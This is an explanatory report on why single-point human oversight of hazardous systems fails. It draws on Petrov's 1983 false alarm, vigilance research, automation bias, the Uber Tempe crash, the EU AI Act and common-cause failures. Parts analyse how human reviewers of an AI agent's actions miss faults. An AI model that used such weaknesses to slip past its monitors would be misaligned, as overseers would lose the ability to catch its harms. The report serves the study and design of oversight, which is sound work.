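# Single-point human oversight of powerful systems: why assumed control fails

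## What is single-point human oversight?

Single-point human oversight is an arrangement in which a hazardous system's safety depends on a single person, organisation or safeguard. The overseer is whoever has the job of noticing a fault and stopping it, such as a pilot, a night-shift operator, a safety department or a regulator. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have studied people in that job for decades, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). The builders and regulators of AI systems now face the same design question.

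The best-known overseer of this kind is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. A siren went off and a screen showed the word "launch". More alarms followed, until the computers had counted five missiles coming from the United States and rated the warning's reliability "highest". According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), his centre's job was to validate such warnings and forward them to the main early-warning command. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that protocol required him to go by the computer readouts, and that all he had to do was reach for the phone to his commanders.

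He phoned headquarters to report a malfunction, but Forden and colleagues say he took no action at all. He doubted the warning partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Radar operators also told him they had registered nothing, though under the protocol their reports counted only as supporting evidence. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that anything could have passed them all in those conditions. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Even so, he was not sure. He later put the odds at 50-50, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) he recalled having no time to think about World War III, only about how far to trust the computer. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had exploded. Forden and colleagues' best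 guess is that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight directly into a satellite's infrared sensors.

Petrov was right, but his success is weak evidence that single-point human oversight works. He was on shift only because a colleague had fallen ill, and he believed that the other officers, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have raised the alarm. The Soviet Union also had only one such night to judge by, and one correct call is little evidence of reliability. Suppose one duty officer judges 99 alarms in 100 correctly and another tosses a coin. The first officer is only about twice as likely as the second to get a single alarm right, and it would take seven correct calls in a row before the evidence favoured the first by more than a hundred to one.

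How much depended on Petrov is also in serious dispute. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues on his site Russian Nuclear Forces (2022) that the popular story assumes a policy of launching on warning, which the Soviet Union did not have. In his account, the alarm went up the chain automatically, at least three layers of command sat above Petrov's centre, and the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command readying the forces for retaliation. The forces would not have launched until nuclear weapons had actually exploded on Soviet soil. Chatham House is less certain that the alarm bypassed Petrov, though it too believes that the Soviet posture was not launch on warning.

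Neither reading of that night gives much reason to rely on a lone overseer. In the popular reading, everything depended on a man who thought he had even odds of being right and who was there by accident. In Podvig's reading, which seems better supported, Petrov was never a single point of oversight, and safety lay mostly in the layers above him and in the decision to wait for explosions.

### Three forms of the same arrangement

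In its simplest form, the single point is one person watching, such as a lone lifeguard at a hotel pool. It can also be one organisation checking itself, such as a restaurant whose only hygiene inspector is its own head chef. Or it can be one technical safeguard on which all the others rely, such as a single battery that powers the smoke alarms, emergency lights and fire-door releases in a block of flats.

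Whether oversight is single-point depends less on how many people are involved than on what else would prevent the harm if the overseer were removed. Petrov had a staff around him, but the satellite warning they faced came from one system with one flaw. A company may employ a hundred safety engineers, but if they all answer to the manager who wants the product released, an outsider should count them as one checker. These forms can also combine, as when a lone operator works for the company he is monitoring and watches a single sensor.

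### What an overseer needs

To control anything, an overseer has to see the problem, understand it, have time to act, have the authority to act, and have a means of stopping the system that works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking when a person can reliably reduce a risk. Their answer is that oversight is effective "if and only if" the person has enough causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Knowledge covers both seeing and understanding; causal power covers both authority and a working stop button. They fold attention into self-control and don't give time a heading of its own, whereas *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on the ways AI might cause catastrophe, does. The "only if" half of their claim is the one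 that matters here. (The "if" half is close to true by definition, since "enough" power already means enough to avert the harm.)

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' own privacy watchdog, has collected cases from real deployments. Between them, EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and Sterz and colleagues supply a failure for each of the five:

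- Seeing. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver watched a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also faulted Uber, whose design did too little to detect a distracted driver.
- Understanding. Courts in the Basque Country use a score called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it, and some followed it without question.
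- Time. Subcontractors that moderate social media give a reviewer seconds to judge a post that software has flagged.
- Authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students came out below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, which had no power to change how the algorithm applied.
- Means. Sterz and colleagues give the plain example of a stop button that doesn't work. Polish job centres had a paper version of it between 2014 and 2019: advisers could formally override the software that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy caseloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers forbade overrides altogether.

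EDPS chose its cases to illustrate a point, so they can't be used to estimate how common each failure is. They do show that one gap is enough for oversight to fail. Even if Ofqual's advisers had understood the algorithm perfectly and had all summer to study it, the grades would still have gone out.

An overseer can stop a fault only if all five conditions hold, so the chance of stopping it cannot exceed the chance that the least likely condition holds, and is usually lower. If each condition holds nine times in ten and they fail independently, all five hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If they tend to fail on the same occasions, the figure is higher, up to 90%. In practice, they often fail together. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, on the assumption that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but according to EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools and understanding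 to challenge it.

The five conditions also assume that the overseer wants to stop the harm. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare records and sent debt notices, staff were formally responsible for reviewing each notice, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review. Sterz and colleagues would call this a failure of fitting intentions, although the intentions at fault were largely management's.

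Petrov's case is a useful test of the list. He could see the alarm, he understood computers better than most officers, and he had a few minutes. His only authority was the right to give an opinion, and his only means was a telephone. If Podvig is correct that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, Petrov could not have stopped it. He could only tell the people who had already received it that he didn't believe it.

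### Safety margins, assurances and layers

In the study of hazardous systems, a safety margin is the distance between how people normally run a system and the point at which it fails. A bridge that carries 20 tonnes and collapses at 60 has a wide margin. An overseer's margin is the time a mistake can go unnoticed before it becomes irreversible, often a matter of minutes. Soviet ground radars might have given the leadership 15 minutes' notice of an attack, and Forden and colleagues explain that satellites were added to extend that to perhaps 30. On Podvig's account, the policy of waiting for explosions provided a far larger margin. Under that policy, a false alarm could reach the top leadership without starting a war.

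An assurance is a statement, to the public, to a regulator or to oneself, that a system is safe or under control. True and false assurances sound alike until something tests them. Chatham House quotes Petrov, who had sat through five false alarms from the warning system, as saying in 2015, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms." Podvig reports that the designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers instead of people. That was also an assurance, and it pointed the officers on duty towards the wrong answer.

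The usual alternative to a single point is layered defence. The standard picture of it is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990. In the model, a row of cheese slices stands between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each slice is a barrier, such as a design rule, an alarm, a trained operator or an inspection, and each has holes that open and close over time. A hazard that gets through one slice normally runs into the next, and harm follows only when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* sets out Reason's distinction between active failures, which are the errors and violations of people at the front line, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design. In the bunker, the latent failure was a satellite system that the Soviet authorities had rushed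 into service.

If one check misses one fault in ten, three such checks in a row let through only one in a thousand, provided they miss for unrelated reasons. But several safeguards can fail together for one shared reason, so an extra safeguard is more useful if its weaknesses differ from those of the others. For example, Forden and colleagues report that the year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite over the Atlantic, so that it always saw the American missile fields from two very different angles and sunlight could dazzle only one of the satellites. The two-person rule, under which neither of two people can act alone, is meant to provide the same kind of protection using humans.

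According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the safety researcher Ronald Westrum told a US government committee in 2000 that he had once watched six speakers in a row show the model's diagram. In the model, holes open at random, which suits a hospital better than a factory whose managers are steadily cutting maintenance. *Patient safety in dentistry*, a 2025 review, treats the model as still valid but notes that thinking about safety has since developed. The model is good enough to describe single-point oversight, which is one slice, or a stack of slices that all depend on the same one.

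### Does a named overseer amount to control?

This report tests the assumption that a named overseer amounts to control. Much law and corporate practice relies on it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when an organisation treats the formal presence of a reviewer as evidence of control. Gaube and colleagues write of an illusion of human control, which arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, raises the question of whether an overseer's mere presence is largely symbolic.

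Human oversight can still be useful. Sterz and colleagues reviewed the literature and call the results mixed. They cite operators who caught the errors of automated systems, and a design in which the software offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the list than when they could choose any answer. EDPS (2026), in a checklist for organisations that automate decisions, claims that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design and on how people carry it out. Gaube and colleagues would have the person who watches in real time work alongside developers who look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers who can force a change. Nobody in this debate argues that humans are useless; the disagreement is about whether an organisation may rely on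 one person as its only safeguard.

Much of the evidence comes from accident reports. Investigators with access to logs, wreckage and witnesses can establish how an accident happened, including who knew what at what minute and why the stop came too late. It is useful to know when the same mechanism appears in otherwise unrelated industries, and *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which applies accident research to failed engineering projects, reports that accidents across industries have similar causes.

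What investigators find also depends partly on the accident model they use. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* contrasts Reason's model with an older one from the 1930s, Heinrich's row of five dominoes, four of which concern the person who made the mistake. An investigator who uses Heinrich's model will tend to blame a careless worker. Petrov believed that his own investigators had tried something similar, blaming human error to avoid admitting that the hardware had flaws. He eventually received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

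Accident reports cannot show how often a mechanism ends in disaster, because they leave out the operations where nothing went wrong. Suppose that nine out of ten disasters involved a lone overseer. If nine out of ten uneventful operations also have a lone overseer, the arrangement makes no difference to the risk. If only one in ten does, the odds of disaster are 81 times higher with a lone overseer than without. The accident reports would look the same in both cases. They also leave out most near misses. The Soviet authorities kept the 1983 alarm secret until the 1990s, and Podvig remarks that false alarms happened all the time. Measuring how often an overseer misses a fault requires counting the faults the overseer catches too. This is easiest in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides in advance how many faults there will be.

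## How much can one human supervisor catch?

In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they flew over the Bay of Biscay.

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step a second, and about once every two minutes it skipped a step. Volunteers had to report each skip. Shalev describes the variations in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Some volunteers watched for two hours without a break, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between. One group got a telephone message after an hour telling them to try harder. Another group watched a second display and heard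 in advance that an aircraft would enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The half-hour rest restored it completely. The phone call sharply improved detection, although waiting for it had made people worse overall. The warning about the danger zone had no effect.

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reproduces curves from three laboratories that each showed volunteers about 30 signals an hour. In one, volunteers missed about 15% of the signals even at the start, and 25% by the end. In the other two, they missed around 30% at the start and slightly under 50% by the end, which came after 80 minutes for one group and two hours for the other.

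The decline is well known, but its size is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and criticized nearly all of them, because few gave volunteers enough practice or measured how visible the signal was at the start. He still found that detection declined over about the first 35 minutes, but the decline was small when the signal stayed still. He attributed the larger declines with moving signals to tired eyes. In some experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources at once, they showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

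### Tired eyes or growing caution

The right remedy depends on why detection falls. Signal detection theory, which reached this field in the early 1960s, separates two possible causes: lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart real signals and harmless events look to the watcher, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how suspicious an event must look before the watcher reports it.

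If a watcher with a d′ of 2 reports everything past the midpoint between a typical harmless event and a typical signal, he catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless events. If he reports only events that look at least as suspicious as a typical signal, he catches 50% and raises a false alarm on 2%, even though his ability to tell signals from harmless events hasn't changed.

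Many experiments suggest that the criterion shifts, because false alarms fall over a watch along with detections, as they would if people were growing more cautious. Others have found that sensitivity also falls, especially when events come quickly. Watchers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from caution in the data. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found all three effects and later studies that supported only caution and lapses.

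People also become more cautious about reporting signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were real signals between 2% and 36%, and people caught a smaller proportion of the signals when they were rarer. So the fewer faults a system produces, the more likely its overseer is to miss the next one.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

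Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing them all would take 8.3 hours without breaks. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions misses one every ten days on average, and one who catches 50% misses one every two days. To miss no more than one a year on average, a reviewer would have to catch 99.7%.

She also has to deal with false alarms. With a d′ of 2 and the midpoint criterion, she would flag about 159 harmless actions a day to catch, on average, slightly less than one harmful one. With the stricter criterion, she would flag only 23 harmless actions a day but miss half the harmful ones. If her employer considers a missed harmful action 135 times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter criterion still gives the best overall result.

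Adding reviewers helps cover the hours but does less to reduce the number of harmful actions missed. If a reviewer rests for half an hour after every half-hour of work, as in Mackworth's experiment, the queue takes over 16 hours, so two people would need to take turns. At 10,000 actions a day, the job needs ten people even without rests, and if each catches 90% of the harmful actions they review, together they miss one a day. Checking a random tenth of the queue cuts the work by nine-tenths, but a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions she sees then catches only 9% of the total.

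Laboratory detection rates are only a rough guide to how much a supervisor will catch. A supervisor can look at an action twice, while the skips in Mackworth's clock test were gone in a second. But a harmful action that looks like ordinary work is much harder to recognise than a skipped step.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognize a harmful action. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to erode that ability. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including handling abnormal situations.

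The operator then loses practice at handling those situations. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. The skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when he takes over, usually after something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Knowledge of the plant also fades. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

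Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm hasn't had that preparation, so he makes his first decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge also thought monitoring was hard. She cited Mackworth's work for the claim that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, which is stronger than Teichner's figures support. She concluded that monitoring requires an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, she wrote, "The human monitor has been given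 an impossible task". The operator can't check the computer's decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The most reliable systems may need the most operator training because they give operators the least practice. Operators may notice this before their managers do. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present.

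*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that specialists who study such operators tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to improvise, because the procedures can't cover every case.

Medical researchers have since found some evidence of skill loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during the examination. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4%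 of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

A drop of a fifth within months among experienced doctors would be alarming if the software caused it. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as workload or which patients had the software. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but one observational study can't establish how fast skill fades or whether it returns.

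### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in a simulated flight task. People with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people with no aid. They also followed the aid's recommendations even when their instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

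*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, navigating badly on the way for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm sounded. All 26 volunteers followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they knew. However, the volunteers were looking for guidance, and nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. They may also have doubted that a university experiment would put them in real danger.

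Recent experiments come closer to the job of checking AI output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from a chatbot. Half the doctors saw only correct suggestions, while the other half saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, although all the doctors had taken a course in using AI. But the trial had no group working unaided, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial was also small and used written cases instead of real patients.

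*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did. The participants were not professional reviewers with careers at stake, but the effect of the extra work of correcting errors should worry any company whose staff can accept an output with one click and must fill in a form to reject it.

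*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* surveys research on explaining a machine's reasoning to its users and reports that explanations do not reliably correct people who rely on the machine's advice too much or too little.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash in Tempe combined most of these problems. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo under computer control hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

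The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber, worried about false alarms, had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The driver was supposed to respond during that second, but an alert sounded only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

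Even an attentive driver could have done little in response to that alert, so the Tempe driver's only real chance of avoiding the crash was to see Herzberg for herself. Boeing made a related assumption about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would react. The vigilance decrement doesn't adequately explain why the Tempe driver had turned to her television show, because 19 minutes is a short time to keep watch.

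Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, while General Motors' Cruise affiliate still used two. A second person might have been busy with other tasks and missed Herzberg too, but a driver would find it harder to watch television on duty with a colleague in the next seat. Uber's test unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. It could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

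The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It faulted Arizona's oversight of self-driving tests as well. After the crash, Uber changed the software and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, better software would have done more to protect Herzberg than an alert driver relying on the car's alarm.

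### Who takes the blame

An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. In its account of her argument, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) says that the human can end up protecting the AI. The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly, because the driver had neglected her job. But Uber had designed that job and faced no criminal penalty for doing so.

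Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when the evidence suggests that they often can't. The requirement still makes the algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject it.

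Weak oversight may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches half the harmful decisions halves the harm, so she increases the total harm only if her presence leads the agency to more than double its use of the algorithm. If she catches 90%, use would have to grow more than tenfold. Green's argument is therefore strongest where reviewers catch very little, or where the agency wouldn't have used the system without them. Few agencies measure what their reviewers catch, so it is hard to know how often that is the case.

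Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of these problems on paper. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

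None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The weakest part of Article 14 is probably its reliance on awareness, because the volunteers whom Mackworth warned about the danger zone did no better, and training in AI did not protect the Pakistani doctors.

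### When human oversight works

The same experiments also show what makes oversight effective. Mackworth found that rest reduced or removed the decline, and that feedback on performance could do the same. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people catch more signals that are strong, last for up to about four seconds, or reach the eye and the ear together. An organisation can arrange all of this fairly cheaply, at least when it knows in advance what a fault looks like.

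Planted test cases can give reviewers more faults to find. People who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, even after the signals become scarce. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners in practice and measures how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. Planted cases avoid that problem if reviewers learn afterwards which ones were planted. Good results on planted cases may still be falsely reassuring if real faults look different.

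Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI. A supervisor is therefore most likely to help with tasks she already does better than the AI, and there will be fewer of these as AI improves.

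Chiodo and colleagues also favor giving the human more to do. They distinguish between people who can only accept or stop a result, people who choose among final options, and people who contribute throughout. With a route planner, the first would take or ignore the suggested route, the second would pick one of several, and the third would answer questions about the trip as the software plans it. More involvement gives a person more chances to notice a mistake, and by Bainbridge's reasoning it also keeps skills in use. Chiodo and colleagues argue from a formal model rather than measured error rates, and they acknowledge that the more the human and the machine share the work, the harder it is to explain the outcome.

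All of these measures depend on having enough time. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if the process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. In somewhat faster failures, well-practised responses could give the operator more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

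## Why do extra checks protect less than their number suggests?

The case for layered defence, including the Swiss cheese model, relies on multiplying miss rates. Two unrelated checks that each miss 1% of faults together miss only 0.01%. This calculation holds only if a fault that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other fault to get past the second.

A second check is often more likely to fail when the first has failed. Two inspectors who trained from the same manual will both overlook whatever the manual leaves out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to quantify it is the beta-factor model.

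### The beta-factor model

The model divides each check's misses into two parts. A share β comes from a cause common to all the checks, and when that cause strikes, they all miss together. The rest happen independently. If each check misses a fraction q of faults, then n checks together miss approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 1% and β is 10%. The common part is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. For two checks, the independent part is 0.9% of 0.9%, or 0.0081%. The pair therefore misses about 0.108% of faults, nearly eleven times the 0.01% given by multiplying 1% by 1%.

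| Number of checks | Missed if all are independent | Missed if 10% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

The second check is still worth having, because it cuts the misses by a factor of nine. The third barely helps, and no number of further checks can bring the total below 0.1%. Halving the shared part, β, to 5% helps much more, because two checks then miss only 0.059%.

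The 10% is only an illustration. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compiles estimates for equipment in US nuclear plants. For components that work in pairs, about 4.7% of failure events between 1980 and 1995 disabled both. In later data sets, the share was between 1.7% and 4.1%. Even at 1.7%, two checks that each miss 1% would together miss about 0.027%, almost three times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently.

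The beta-factor model also underestimates the benefit of a third check, because it leaves out causes that disable two components but not the third. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a more detailed model that counts those cases separately. With the same 1% miss rate per check and estimates from 1995 to 2005, that model puts the chance that all three checks miss at about 0.006%. The third check therefore reduces misses by a factor of more than four, compared with a factor of 100 if the checks failed independently.

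A shared cause can be hard to see in advance. The NRC's handbook for risk analysts lists four kinds of link between components: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. The flooding at Fukushima was an environmental link. Organisations can also share a supplier, as four AI developers did with a contractor in 2026. Buying different equipment removes only some of the links. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant, some feedwater pumps were driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, but in 1998 the packing failed in both kinds. The handbook advises against modelling such failures explicitly because the data are so thin, and notes that analysts may underestimate the risk as a result.

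### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau with 162 passengers and a crew of ten. The crew could fly the aircraft, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, home if one engine failed, but all three failed. NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the failures to a routine job that two mechanics had done overnight.

Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug that catches metal particles in the oil, an early sign of damage. The mechanics had to replace all three detectors and fit new O-rings, the seals that keep the oil in. They had always collected detectors from the foreman's office with the seals already on. That night the cabinet there was empty, so one of them drew three from the stock room, in sealed packages with tags marking them as serviceable. None had seals, but neither mechanic checked. When they turned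 each engine on its starter for about ten seconds, they saw no leak.

Nineteen minutes after take-off, the No. 2 engine's oil pressure warning came on. The crew shut that engine down and turned back. Then the gauges for the other two engines fell to zero. The crew told air traffic control that the gauges were probably faulty, since the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil".

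That calculation was correct for independent leaks. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 chip detectors since October 1981, and it had recorded 12 earlier incidents of oil loss. At that rate, roughly one in 8,000, the chance of three unrelated leaks on one flight would be one in almost 600 billion. The crew also understood that such a coincidence pointed to a shared cause, and asked the maintenance base whether the gauges had a common power supply, which the quantity gauges did. But leaks in all the engines could have a shared cause too, because two colleagues had fitted the engines with parts from a single batch on the same night.

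The other two engines stopped five minutes apart. The aircraft glided for nearly five minutes, down to about 4,000 feet, while a separate auxiliary power unit kept the controls working. The crew then restarted the No. 2 engine and landed in Miami without injuries.

Eastern changed the detectors so often because of an earlier safety measure. In September 1981, after several engine failures in flight, Rolls-Royce had recommended inspecting the detectors about every 25 flight hours instead of every 250. Eastern went from inspecting them roughly every 90 hours to every 22, which gave its mechanics about four times as many chances to make a mistake. Servicing one engine per night would probably have limited the damage from a bad batch to one engine.

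The spare engines had also made the problem look minor. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), crews had shut down one engine in eight of the 12 earlier incidents, and the remaining engines had been enough each time. The federal inspector responsible for Eastern knew about all 12, but he attributed each to an individual mechanic who hadn't followed instructions and didn't see them as signs of one larger problem.

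### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An organisation can try to avoid shared causes of failure by having different people do the same work separately. In the software version of this, called N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

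Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

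Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. Given that Irvine program's overall failure rate, the expected number of shared failures by chance was less than one.

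The students had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. Programs with quite different faults also failed together when an unusual input was hard to handle in several ways. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) formally modeled these joint failures and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent them.

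Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, disagreed. He and several former students blamed the results on casual programming and inadequate testing, and said their own experiments had come out differently. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after presenting their first results. They said the UCLA studies had counted faults but never tested whether the programs failed independently. By then, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities, and had also found that they did not fail independently.

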